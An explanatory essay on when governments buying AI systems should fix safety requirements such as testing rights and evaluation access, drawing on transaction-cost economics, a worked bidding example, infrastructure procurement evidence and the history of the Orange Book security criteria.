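# Setting safety requirements before choosing a supplier when governments buy AI

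## How governments buy AI systems and where safety requirements can enter

Public bodies get much of their AI through public procurement, the process by which governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that five of the seven American cities they studied had no capacity to build their own AI systems. They also cite a 2023 statement by Senator Gary Peters that more than half of the AI tools in federal agencies came from commercial vendors.

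A government that buys an AI system rather than building it has little direct say over how engineers train the model or what they test it for. Its influence comes mostly through documents, especially the contract and the specification, which sets out what the system must do and what the supplier must show about it. A safety requirement can enter at almost any point between the first idea for a purchase and the last renewal, but it has more force at some points than at others.

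To illustrate the stages, suppose a benefits agency wants a system that reads claimants' files and recommends decisions to caseworkers.

### What people mean by a safety requirement

Some safety requirements concern how the system must behave. For case-handling software, the agency might require that a caseworker can override every recommendation and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision, as *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Other requirements call for evidence, such as test results, an account of the training data, and error rates for different groups of claimants. A third kind gives the agency rights, such as the right to test the system, hold back an update or switch the system off. A right to test also requires evaluation access, meaning the model access, documents, logs and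 permissions that a tester needs.

A contract can promise accuracy without requiring the supplier to show results or allowing the agency to check them, and such a promise is worth little. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) read 39 completed copies of the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of American state and local governments drew up for vendors. Twenty-one of the 39 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. Twenty-two of the 39 gave little or no useful information about training data. But the form was voluntary, and vendors said in interviews that competitors might read their answers. They might disclose much more in confidence, with a contract at stake.

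Usage restrictions are limits that the supplier places on what the customer may do with its model. They differ from the buyer's requirements, which bind the supplier, although both sides may call their terms "safety". The two can conflict. For example, the benefits agency could specify a system that scores every claimant for fraud risk when the model developer's terms forbid automated scoring of individuals. Unless someone compares the documents before the contract is signed, the agency will have paid for a use that it has also agreed to avoid.

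### Who is on the other side of the contract

The company that signs a contract with the government to supply an AI system often did not make the underlying model. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. A cloud company may run a model on its own servers and sell access to it. A reseller or integrator holds the contract with the government and supplies either that access or a product built around the model.

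An integrator working for the benefits agency would control the caseworker's screen, the instructions that go to the model with each file, and the logs. It would not control the training, and it might have no say over when the developer replaces one version with another. It may also know little about the model. Vendors that built on models such as GPT-4 told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not answer questions about training data or the model's internals because they had never had that information.

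A contract with the integrator does not by itself oblige the developer to do anything. If the agency wants notice of model changes, or tests that go deeper than the integrator's product, the integrator needs a matching promise from the developer, who can refuse without ever dealing with the agency. Such promises may also become harder to get as systems act more autonomously. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicts that providers will resist promising customers how such systems will perform, because their unwanted actions are hard to foresee. The reasoning seems sound, though this is a forecast rather than a finding.

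### One purchase, from need to renewal

The agency starts by defining what it needs. For American federal agencies, the Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers this step and most later ones, though not for national security systems or the intelligence agencies. Staff from purchasing, security, privacy and legal teams list the likely risks and make a first judgement on whether the use is "high-impact", which means roughly that the output will be the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Safety requirements at this point are decisions about scope, such as allowing the system to recommend but not decide, or not buying it at all. No supplier is involved yet, but colleagues who want the system quickly may well object.

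The agency next talks to potential suppliers and can raise possible requirements as questions, such as whether they would let it test each new version or could report error rates by group. A supplier can answer "no" at this stage without penalty, and the agency learns which requirements would leave it without bidders. Under the federal memorandum, agencies should also seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including on their own networks if those have unusual features.

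The agency then writes the specification, where it can make a safety demand mandatory. Any bid that doesn't meet a mandatory requirement is excluded, whatever its price. Abbasi and colleagues describe drafting as translating a principle into a requirement and then into a clause. For example, "human oversight" becomes a working override function, and the clause names the people who may use it. A supplier can still refuse the requirement by not bidding, but it then gives up the contract. If no supplier bids, the agency has to reconsider the requirement.

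In Britain the agency invites bids by publishing a tender notice. Under the government's guidance *Competitive Tendering Procedures*, updated in May 2026, it may not do so until the notice and its attached documents give suppliers enough information to prepare their bids. After publication, an agency running a competition with several stages may add detail or sub-criteria to its award criteria, the published and weighted measures by which it scores admissible bids, but it may not add new criteria.

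The agency then scores the bids. A British buyer must choose the bid that meets its requirements and does best on the award criteria. Safety can be one of those criteria, but it then only earns points, so a supplier can offer thin evidence or limited test access and still win on price or other qualities. Federal agencies must also test the proposed systems as far as practicable, rather than score only written answers.

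After scoring, the agency may name a preferred supplier, which proceeds to signing the contract while the other bidders stand down. British buyers can use this stage to confirm commitments or for limited negotiation, provided they announced the stage in advance and the talks do not change who wins. If the agency first raises a safety requirement at this point, the supplier can refuse it knowing that its rivals are no longer competing. This is the first stage at which the agency risks hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to extract better terms.

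Before signing, the British agency must explain its decision to the bidders, publish an award notice and wait at least eight working days. Safety depends on what the contract contains by then. The federal memorandum is fairly demanding about these terms. Vendors must give agencies the access and time to complete independent evaluations, which agencies should run on data that the vendor cannot see. An agency may let the vendor do the testing, but must then watch closely and get results detailed enough to verify. The memorandum also encourages terms under which a new version has to meet performance standards before it goes live, or the vendor rolls it back. Either side can reject such terms until the contract is signed, after which each can hold the other to them.

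At deployment, the agency can run an acceptance test in which caseworkers try the system on realistic files. If the contract made passing the test a condition of acceptance, the agency can reject a system that fails. Without that condition, it may have to negotiate a fix with the supplier. The supplier may also decline or charge for any new demand the agency makes during the life of the contract.

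An agency can, at least in principle, renegotiate terms when a contract comes up for renewal. Its bargaining power depends on its switching cost, which is the money, time and disruption of replacing the supplier. Federal agencies also have a legal basis for seeking new terms, because the memorandum applies to options to extend existing contracts that they exercise from the end of September 2025. It can therefore eventually cover older contracts that have no AI terms.

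### Routes through and around the sequence

Few purchases go through every stage. In an open competition, any supplier may submit one bid, and the buyer chooses among the bids without negotiating changes. Section 20 of the *Procurement Act 2023* calls this the "open procedure". It also allows a "competitive flexible procedure", which is any other form of competition the buyer considers appropriate, including a negotiated one. In a negotiated competition, the buyer may draw up a shortlist, discuss the requirement, watch demonstrations and ask for improved bids, but it has to state in the tender notice that it may negotiate.

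A framework agreement is a set of standing terms with several suppliers, under which public bodies place individual orders. Orders follow the framework's terms, so a department will find it harder to get a safety right that the framework lacks. A direct award gives the contract to one supplier without a competition, which British law allows only in limited circumstances. A pilot is a small trial of a working system, run either as one stage of a competition or on its own. A buyer can learn about the product from a stand-alone pilot, but the pilot does not settle the terms of a later contract.

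Johnson and colleagues have looked most closely at how often real purchases follow these routes. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees of the seven cities, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and read procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Their study is good evidence of how purchases can go, but weak evidence of how often they go that way. They recruited through their own contacts and then through introductions, which skewed the sample towards large cities, and they did not interview vendors.

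Cities that ran a full competition tended to follow six standard steps. They typically began with a request for proposals that described the city's needs, and vendors answered in detail. In one city, ten evaluators scored each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then met to pick three vendors for a live demonstration. Some cities also needed the council's approval for every contract. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, and they often did not renegotiate afterwards. Several employees regretted the terms when problems appeared in use. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

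Many purchases bypassed the sequence. Staff could use a government purchasing card for tools priced below a set threshold, sign up for free services, accept donated software, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government had already negotiated. For purchases below the threshold, cities accepted the vendor's terms of use unchanged. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities in these ways, which is plausible, though they relied on interviews rather than a count. The thresholds are meant to sort purchases by risk, but price is a poor measure of risk for AI. One employee, for example, used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to its vendor.

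Three of the seven cities had responded by setting up an AI review outside the formal purchasing process, which could also catch free tools. The reviewers' power varied greatly. In one city, an IT director turned down a purchase after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. Her position was stronger because the city had made the review compulsory before the vendor arrived. In other cities, reviewers met similar refusals but the purchases went ahead.

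All of this predates most current AI rules in American cities, and several of those cities were then running their first AI reviews. Later work does not suggest that much has changed. The coalition behind the FactSheet has grown from about 150 member agencies at its launch in March 2024 to more than 600 public bodies, but the sheets still contain little information. Jae Yeon Kim and Aniket Kesari, in the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use*, published in June 2026, analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They classed 77 per cent of the provisions as standard boilerplate, 5.3 per cent as dealing with transparency and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. A share of clauses is a crude measure, since one well-drafted clause can achieve as much as twenty others. Perhaps more telling, they found governments acquiring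 AI through renewals of broader technology contracts, whose original specifications may have had nothing to do with AI. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) also describes cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations that add AI features to existing systems without triggering a review, although it relies on earlier research for this point.

Suppose the benefits agency wants to run its own tests on every new version of the model before caseworkers see it. It could make this a mandatory requirement, award points for it, ask the preferred supplier for it, or raise it after a bad update. The clause might be worded identically in each case, but a company that refuses it during the competition risks losing the contract, while refusing it after signature may carry very little risk. However, the agency knows least about the system early on, and a demand that nobody can meet will drive bidders away. How much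 does a buyer gain by settling its safety requirements before it chooses a supplier, and which of them can safely wait?

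## How bargaining power changes once a supplier is chosen

The economist Oliver Williamson studied how the relationship between a buyer and a supplier changes after the buyer has chosen. His theory predicts that the benefits agency will usually pay more for its testing clause after signing the contract than before. It also predicts that the timing will hardly matter for some purchases, which may include some purchases of AI.

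### The fundamental transformation

Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, considers deals in which one side must spend money on something that has little value outside the deal. A manufacturer might build a machine to make a part for a single customer. If the deal collapses, the manufacturer has no comparable use for the machine, and the customer cannot get the part elsewhere on good terms. Many companies may have competed for the order, but once the manufacturer has built the machine, it and the customer depend on each other. Economists call this bilateral monopoly. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, named the change from many bidders to one partner the "fundamental transformation".

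The transformation depends on that specialised spending. Williamson argues that without it, the winning supplier has no advantage over the companies it beat. It may keep supplying the customer for years, but only because it continues to match what its rivals would offer.

Besides spending on machines, Williamson includes staff training, skills people learn on the job, and the shorthand two organisations develop for talking to each other. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) adds that some of these investments build up only while the contract runs and reduce competition at renewal. After a year with its new system, the benefits agency will have connected it to the claims records, trained caseworkers to use it, and taken it through security and legal checks. Little of that work would carry over to another supplier, so most of it becomes a switching cost.

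Each side's bargaining position depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if the negotiation fails. Before the award, the agency's outside option is the next-best bid. Afterwards, it is to run a new competition and pay the switching cost, or to go without what it wanted. The gap between those positions limits hold-up. Williamson cites a measure from the economists Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian, which compares an asset's value to its present user with its value to the next-best user. If the agency's connections and training are worth £5 million with the current supplier and nothing with any other, the supplier can extract up to £5 million before the agency would do better to leave.

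A contract that covered every future event would prevent all this, but nobody can write one. Williamson considers using a general clause instead, in which both sides promise to behave responsibly when something unforeseen happens. He thinks this would work if everyone were honest, but courts cannot enforce such a vague promise, and companies can misstate what a change would cost them. He assumes only that some companies will do this some of the time, and that a buyer can rarely tell which ones in advance. A promise of "reasonable cooperation" with safety testing has the same weakness. Williamson thinks trust between the people who run the contract often restrains bad behaviour, but an agency can hardly specify trust in a tender.

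### Pricing one clause at two moments

Suppose three bidders, A, B and C, could supply the agency's system at costs of £15 million, £16 million and £17 million. The bidder with the lowest cost wins and is paid the second-lowest cost, roughly as happens when bidders undercut one another until only one is left. Without a testing clause, A wins at £16 million and makes a profit of £1 million. The right to test every new version would be worth £6 million to the agency and cost any supplier £2 million to provide.

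If the agency puts the clause in the tender, all three costs rise by 2 and A wins at 18. The agency pays 2 more for something worth 6, so it gains 4.

Now suppose A has already won at 16 without the clause, and the agency asks for it. The agency could threaten to end the contract and run a new competition with the clause included. Switching would cost it 5. Without A competing, B would win and charge 19, because that is C's cost with the clause. The agency would spend 24 in total and get an extra benefit worth 6, leaving it 2 worse off than if it had stayed with A without the clause. A can work this out too, so it has no reason to believe the threat.

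A deal is still possible, because the clause is worth 6 to the agency and costs A only 2. If they split the surplus of 4 equally, A charges 4 for the clause and the agency gains 2, half of what it would have gained in the tender. A's profit rises from 1 to 3.

The result is worse for the agency if A finds testing expensive. Suppose the clause costs A 7, perhaps because A cannot run a new version separately from the live system, while B and C can still provide it for 2. If the clause is in the tender, B wins at 19. The agency pays 3 more than it would have paid A without the clause, but the clause is worth 6 to the agency, so it gains 3 overall. If the agency asks for the clause after A has won, A needs at least 7 and the agency will pay at most 6, so they never agree.

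| When the agency asks for the clause | The clause costs every supplier 2 | The clause costs A 7, and B and C 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In the tender | A wins at 18; the agency gains 4 | B wins at 19; the agency gains 3 |
| After A has won at 16 | A charges 4 for the clause; the agency gains 2 | No agreement; the agency gains nothing |

A safety clause set before the supplier is chosen therefore costs less, and it also makes the agency more likely to choose a supplier that can easily meet it. The choice of supplier probably matters more for safety than the price, because an agency that overpays for a testing right can still run the tests.

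The arithmetic assumes that the bidders do not collude, that everyone knows the clause's cost and value, that A stays out of any new competition, and that the agency can end A's contract for no more than the switching cost. The equal split is a convention. If A could make the final offer, it would charge nearly 6 and the agency would gain almost nothing. If the agency could make the final offer, it would pay little more than 2 and do about as well as in the tender. If the switching cost were below 3, the agency would do better to hold a new competition than to go without the clause, so A would have to take that threat seriously.

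A less obvious assumption is that no bidder expects the late request. If all three expect the agency to come back and pay 4 for the clause, each can count on a further profit of 2 and cut its opening bid by that much. A then wins at 14 and sells the clause for 4, so the agency pays 18 in total, the same as if it had put the clause in the tender. The total also matches the tender result when the clause costs A 7. B and C cut their bids but A cannot, so B wins at 15 and the agency pays 19 in total.

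If bidders had perfect foresight, it would make no difference whether an agency set its safety requirements before or after choosing a supplier. Williamson accepts that bidders may allow for later advantages in their opening bids, but he regards this as a risky strategy for them. To do this with AI, a bidder would have to guess which tests an agency will want in two years, on a version of the model that does not exist yet.

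### Evidence from hospitals, waterworks and roads

Williamson's own case study comes close to the example. In 1970 Oakland, California, invited bids for a cable television franchise. Companies competed on the monthly fee for a basic service, while the city left the content of a second tier open and planned to settle its price with the winner. Focus Cable won with a bid of $1.70, less than half the next lowest. In March 1971 it asked to charge $4.45 a month for the second tier, and the city approved the price a day later. Most subscribers took both tiers, at $6.15. Competition had held down the price of the basic service, which the city had put out to bid. Williamson concedes that Oakland had more trouble than most franchises, and nobody knows what the second tier would have cost if companies had bid for it.

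*Improving the PFI tendering process* (2007), by Britain's National Audit Office, covers contracts under the Private Finance Initiative. Companies financed, built and ran hospitals, schools and other facilities for an annual charge, usually for 25 years or more. The auditors looked at central government projects in England, including schools and hospitals, worth £20 million or more. They sent questionnaires to all 49 such projects that closed between April 2004 and May 2006, and 46 replied. They also interviewed contractors, advisers and officials.

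The auditors judged that one third of the projects had major changes after a preferred bidder was chosen, such as a different mix of new buildings and refurbishment. Changes at this stage averaged just over £4 million a year per project, or 17 per cent of the project's value. This figure counts both additions and reductions, and the annual charge usually ended up within 10 per cent of where it had started. That was partly because 30 per cent of authorities dealt with cost pressures by lengthening the contract, which lowers each year's payment but raises the total.

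One of the auditors' case studies also illustrates what an outside option is worth. At Queen Mary's Hospital in Roehampton, health trusts added mental health facilities to a deal without running a separate competition for them, which raised the deal's present value from around £350 million to £650 million. The trusts had considered a new tender, which they estimated would cost only £160,000, but they did not want the delay of seven to nine months. Although they had no rival offer to compare with the bidder's price, they got an independent estimate of the cost, made the bidder open its books, and negotiated a reduction of 5 to 6 per cent.

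Kirklees council had to use its outside option when its preferred bidder for a group of special schools got into financial trouble in 2004. The runner-up agreed to step in, but the council had to accept an increase for construction inflation and new prices for some of the risks, and it dropped one school to stay within budget. Some authorities keep a losing bidder in reserve for this purpose, but the National Audit Office found that the arrangement tends to lose credibility after a few months. It also found that talks with a single bidder lasted 15 months on average.

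This is good evidence that terms change a lot after competition ends, but weaker evidence of hold-up, because the auditors had no comparison group of projects that had settled everything early and authorities often wanted the changes themselves. But procuring teams did complain that contractors, once chosen, ignored signed commitments and missed deadlines. Nearly all departments and advisers agreed that, without competition, no method of checking the cost of a change could guarantee value for money.

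According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Sixty-Third Report* of 2007, new procurement rules had by then limited authorities to asking bidders to "fine tune, specify and clarify their bids" after the competitive phase. But needs keep changing after a contract is signed. The National Audit Office's *Making changes in operational PFI projects* (2008) found that public bodies had spent over £180 million in 2006 on changes to projects already running, generally without getting value for money, although contractors had handled urgent requests promptly.

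If lost outside options are the reason, renegotiation should be rarer where a government can turn to someone else. Data in Guasch's *Granting and Renegotiating* (2004) allow a rough test. He compiled data on more than 1,000 concessions, contracts under which a company runs a public service such as a water system or a toll road, that governments in Latin America and the Caribbean granted between 1985 and 2000. The parties renegotiated 30 per cent of them, not counting scheduled price reviews. The share was 74 per cent in water and sanitation and 55 per cent in transport, but far lower in telecommunications and energy. Guasch attributes the difference partly to competition in those two sectors, where a government could usually find another operator if one threatened to walk away. The comparison is suggestive at best, since nearly all the telecommunications projects were outright privatisations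 rather than concessions.

Renegotiation in Guasch's sample also came early, on average 2.2 years after the award of contracts that were supposed to run for 15 to 30 years. *Renegotiations* (Engel, Fischer and Galetovic, 2014) reports that by 2006 Chile had renegotiated 47 of the 50 concessions that its public works ministry had awarded since 1992.

Another of Guasch's results complicates the case for settling terms through competition. The parties renegotiated only 8 per cent of concessions awarded without competition, a far smaller share than of those awarded competitively. Companies that negotiate directly may get such good terms that they have no reason to reopen them, or companies in a competition may bid too low because they expect to improve the deal later. Both explanations are plausible, and the second should worry the benefits agency, because a supplier can accept a testing clause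 in order to win and ask to narrow it two years later. The clause would still help the agency, because the supplier would need the agency's consent to change it.

Governments also exploit their suppliers. A company cannot take its waterworks away, and Guasch describes mayors who cancel agreed price rises before an election. In *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, Guasch, Laffont and Straub study renegotiations led by governments, using data on 307 water and transport projects in five countries. Investors demand higher returns to cover this risk, which Guasch estimates adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the cost of capital, depending on the country and sector. If a government habitually adds safety demands after signing AI contracts, bidders could likewise raise their prices or stay away next time.

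Changing a contract after it is awarded costs money even when neither side takes advantage of the other. Patrick Bajari, Stephanie Houghton and Steven Tadelis, in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (2014), studied bids for highway paving contracts in California, where the work often changes later. They used a statistical model to infer from the bids how much contractors expected to lose through disruption and haggling over such changes. These adaptation costs came to between 7.5 and 14 per cent of the winning bid, much more than the profit margins contractors earned from market power or private information. The estimate depends on the model, which assumes that contractors can anticipate changes when they bid, but it suggests that a buyer who leaves the work vague pays more in the initial price as well as later.

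### How far this applies to AI

Unlike a city with one waterworks, a benefits agency that rents access to a general-purpose model may be able to switch suppliers. If its software can send the same files to another company's model after a few days' work, the current developer has no special bargaining power. Williamson's theory implies that the transformation from competition to dependence on one supplier is then weak, and that the agency could raise a new requirement late without losing much. The transformation should be stronger with an integrator's product, which ties together the claims records, the caseworkers' screens and the agency's own approvals. An agency might therefore be able to replace the model fairly easily but still depend on the integrator.

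The percentages from private finance and concessions should not be used to predict AI contracts, because they come from assets that last for decades and are very expensive to duplicate. AI contracts tend to be shorter, which gives the buyer more chances to leave. But a developer may replace the model several times within one contract, and each new version can raise a safety question that the original price didn't cover. The highway study is perhaps the closest parallel, because it deals with fairly ordinary contracts and frequent adjustments, though engineers can measure an extra mile of asphalt much more easily than an agency can estimate the work of re-testing a model.

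No study seems to have compared AI purchases that fixed their safety terms before choosing a supplier with purchases that raised them afterwards. The closest evidence is the interviews by Johnson and colleagues, which include the IT director who could turn down a secretive vendor because a review was compulsory. Her case fits the theory, but the cities also differed in size, staff and political backing. A proper comparison would need a record of the clauses that buyers requested but didn't get, which signed contracts don't show. The case for acting early therefore rests on the theory, experience in other sectors and a few anecdotes about AI.

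### What a government's custom is worth to a frontier developer

In the worked example, all three bidders wanted the contract enough to put a price on the clause, but a frontier developer might decline to bid. Asking early therefore helps the government only as far as the developer wants the contract, and for some of these companies the direct revenue from it is small.

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. In February 2026 Anthropic stated that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, a figure that scales up a recent month or so of revenue to a full year. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million evenly over two years, it would pay $100 million a year, or about 0.7 per cent of that figure. It may spend far less, and the share would shrink as Anthropic's other business grew. Losing such a contract would hardly threaten the company,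 which later refused the Pentagon's request to drop some of its usage restrictions.

By contrast, an integrator that mainly sells software to public bodies might depend on one large agency for much of its income. The threat of exclusion would then matter a great deal to it, even if it still needs the developer's agreement to some of the tests.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered American federal agencies a year's use of their products for a nominal one dollar, so they clearly expected some benefit beyond the fee. Part of that benefit may be reputation, because banks and hospitals may trust a system more if a government has checked and adopted it. The offers also look much like the low opening bids in the example, which a company makes when it expects to earn more once the customer relies on its product. The motive matters to the buyer because a developer that wants the government's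 endorsement has a reason to accept safety terms both now and later, while one that is counting on switching costs has a reason to be generous only at the start.

Security clearance has a similar double effect. A company that has passed the checks for classified work can compete for contracts that are closed to most of its rivals, and it will not want to waste the money it spent on them. But the checks also reduce the number of companies the government can turn to. If only two developers have clearance, the government's outside option is poor even before it signs a contract.

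Developers also have to think about precedent, because if one government obtains the right to test unreleased versions, others will ask for it too. Suppose each of the three bidders expects that granting the testing clause here will force it to grant the same clause to other customers, at a further cost of 3. Their costs then rise by 5 instead of 2, A wins at 21, compared with 16 without the clause, and the agency gains only 1. If the further cost were above 4, the agency would do better to leave the clause out, even in a competition. Precedent can also make the clause cheaper for later customers. A second government that asks for an identical clause may get it almost free, because the developer has already built the test access and trained the staff to run it, so governments have a good reason to copy one another's wording.

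A developer has more to lose by refusing a clause when government departments pool their demand. A developer that refuses one agency's clause can still sell to the rest of the public sector, but if a central purchasing body writes the clause into terms that every department must use, refusing it would mean losing sales to all of them. Pooling only works if departments keep to the shared terms, because a developer that can make a separate deal with an impatient ministry has much less to lose.

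Smaller states have less of everything on this list. Their budgets are small, few foreign buyers treat their approval as a sign of quality, and they may have no classified market to offer. But agreeing to a small state's clause sets just as damaging a precedent for the developer, because a large government can cite it. A developer therefore has more reason to refuse a small state than a large one, even when both ask for the same rights. Small states could buy together, or adopt wording that a larger buyer has already won. A small state that buys alone will probably do better to insist only on terms that several suppliers already offer, so that if one refuses, it can buy from another.

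## Which requirements to fix before the tender and which to leave open

If suppliers gain bargaining power once they are chosen, an agency has a reason to write down every safety requirement before inviting bids. Many procurement lawyers would support doing so, mostly for other reasons. Economists who study complex purchases are less keen, and an American attempt to write computer security requirements before purchase had poor results.

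### The case for settling everything first

A public buyer must treat all bidders equally. Suppose the benefits agency tells one bidder in a meeting that it will want to test each new version of the model, and the others learn this only after they have submitted prices. The first bidder has an advantage, and the others may have grounds for a legal challenge. If the requirement is in the tender documents, every bidder learns of it at the same time. Setting it out there also limits officials' ability to add conditions that suit a bidder they favour after reading the bids.

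Vague requirements make bids hard to compare. If the tender requires "appropriate support for safety testing", one company may price a quarterly summary of its own results, while another prices a separate copy of every new version for the agency's testers. The company offering less will look cheaper. If the tender specifies a separate copy of every new version, a notice period and a number of hours of engineers' time, the agency can compare prices for the same support.

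Fixed requirements also make it easier to refuse concessions. An official under pressure from a persuasive supplier and a minister who wants the system by spring is in a stronger position if she has no power to give way. Thomas Schelling made this point about bargaining in general in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A mandatory requirement limits her in this way because, if she waived it for one bidder, any company that had met it or had not bid because of it could complain.

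Early requirements favour suppliers that can comply cheaply, as in the three-bidder example. If the agency publishes the requirements far enough ahead, other companies have time to catch up. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this happened in cybersecurity. The American government made compliance a condition of winning federal contracts, and governments and industries elsewhere adopted its framework. CSET wants similar rules for AI, but it warns that audits are costly and would reserve them for the riskier systems.

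### What the buyer does not yet know

All of this assumes the agency knows what to ask for. Victor Goldberg, in *Competitive Bidding and the Production of Precontract Information* (1977), argued that with complex goods much of the buyer's difficulty is finding out what to buy, and that suppliers often know more about this than the buyer. But a supplier that works out a better design during a competition has little reason to share it, because the buyer may hand the idea to a cheaper rival. An AI company might know, for example, that its model makes more mistakes on scanned handwriting than on typed forms. If the tender asks only for overall accuracy, the company can answer truthfully without mentioning the handwriting.

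Writing a complete specification also costs money. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models a buyer who chooses how to pay the supplier and how much to spend on design before signing. A more complete design leaves fewer changes to renegotiate later, but planning for every possible problem in a complex project is too expensive. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier keeps whatever it saves, so it works efficiently, but every change means haggling over a new price. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the supplier's costs and a fee, which makes changes easier but gives the supplier less reason to save. Bajari and Tadelis conclude that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects.

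The benefits agency can use different methods for different parts of the purchase. It could pay a fixed price for the case-handling system, whose functions it can describe fairly well, and agreed day rates for help with tests it cannot yet describe. It would need to check the supplier's timesheets, since a company that charges by the day earns more when the work takes longer.

Private buyers, who can generally choose how to select a contractor, often avoid competitive bidding. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) examined private contracts for non-residential buildings in Northern California, awarded between 1995 and 2000. The owners negotiated almost half of them. The analysis suggests that auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, its design is incomplete and few bidders are available. It also suggests that auctions can stop the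 owner from using the contractor's expertise while the design is still open.

Many AI purchases fit that description. But the study mainly shows what owners chose, and they may have chosen badly, or negotiated out of habit or friendship. An official who prefers a contractor she knows also invites suspicion of favouritism, unlike a private owner spending her own money. For public buyers, the findings are a stronger reason to talk to suppliers before finalising the specification than to abandon competition.

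### What a lost bidder costs

A strict requirement may drive away suppliers that would otherwise have competed on price. In *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, Bulow and Klemperer (1996) argue that someone selling a company gains more from one additional bidder than from negotiating skill. They note that competitive bidding among suppliers likewise produces lower average prices than negotiation with fewer suppliers.

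In Bulow and Klemperer's simplest example, a seller faces one buyer, whose private valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's best strategy is to demand 0.5 and refuse to bargain. The buyer accepts half the time, so the seller expects 0.25. A second seller has no bargaining power and must accept the auction price, but she has two such buyers. The price rises until the buyer with the lower valuation drops out, at one third on average. The extra bidder is therefore worth more than the power to make a final offer. Bulow and Klemperer prove more generally that a seller expects more revenue from an auction with one extra bidder than from the best possible negotiation without that bidder.

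The proof requires that the bidders' valuations come from the same distribution and that each bidder is "serious", meaning willing to pay at least what the seller thinks the company is worth. In the example, if the second buyer is serious only some of the time, the auction brings in nothing when he isn't, so it does better than the final offer only if he is serious more than three quarters of the time. If bidders' information is related, the result also depends on limits on how the seller may negotiate.

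A company that could never give the agency adequate test access was not a "serious bidder" for the system the agency needs, so the agency loses little if a safety requirement keeps that company away. The agency loses more when a requirement deters a company that could have supplied a safe system, for example because the tender asks for a certificate that takes a year to get.

The number of remaining bidders also matters. Suppose suppliers' costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between £10 million and £20 million, and the winner is paid the second-lowest cost. The expected price is about £16.7 million with two bidders and £15 million with three, so the third saves the agency £1.7 million. A sixth bidder would save it less than £0.5 million. So a safety clause worth £1 million more than it costs would justify losing the sixth bidder but not the third. The agency can usually count the likely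 bidders before it publishes anything by asking suppliers which draft requirements would stop them from bidding.

The 1996 model takes the number of bidders as given and, as the working paper *Does a Seller Really Want Another Bidder?* points out in response, does not address how the additional bidder is attracted. In a later paper, Bulow and Klemperer find that auctions are inefficient when entry is costly, because companies that instead decided one after another could learn from earlier bids before spending the money. Requiring extensive test evidence from every bidder makes an AI tender costly to enter. The agency could first ask for a short statement, then request the full evidence only from shortlisted companies.

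Detailed requirements can also favour the incumbent. After two years with one product, the agency's staff will tend to write requirements that describe it, even if unintentionally. They might ask for a confidence score beside every recommendation because the current system has one, although a rival product flags doubtful files in a different way that works just as well. A requirement that the system "must alert the caseworker when a recommendation is unreliable", with a test of whether caseworkers notice, allows both designs.

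### The Orange Book

In the early 1970s the American armed forces wanted computers that could hold secret files while serving people without clearance to read them. Years of research produced prototypes but no ready supply of such machines. In the late 1970s the Department of Defense instead began to write criteria that commercial manufacturers could build to. It published them in August 1983 as the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book. Lipner (2015), who worked on the early research and reviewed the criteria before publication, recounts this history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

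The book sorted products into classes from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. At C2, a system had to control who could open which files, keep audit records, and prevent data left over from deleted files from appearing in new ones. From B1 upwards, it also had to label files by their classification and stop programs from copying secret material to places where less trusted users could read it. A1 required a formally verified design. Teams working for the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, decided which class each product met.

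Manufacturers were expected to start at C2 and move quickly to the higher classes. By 1990, 12 evaluations at C2 were complete and three products had a B1 rating, but only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or above. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security product that year because too few customers wanted it. The National Academies reported in 1991 that high development costs and a market that looked small had made secure systems a significant risk for vendors.

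Demand was stronger for the modest C2 class. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Most large manufacturers had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and it became hard for agencies to buy a commercial operating system without that evaluation. Even so, completed evaluations across all classes did not peak until 1994, when there were 17.

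Much of the trouble was deciding what the criteria meant. An early draft named real systems as examples of each class, but these were later removed. IBM's security product RACF, which the draft had listed as a candidate for C2, received only C1 in 1984, apparently because it lacked protection against leftover data. Manufacturers and evaluators also argued about whether channels between programs counted as "named objects", and how far the controls applied to staff in the machine room. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries. One from 1988 defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators, who had the final say, also came to demand far more design documentation for C2 products than the book had asked for.

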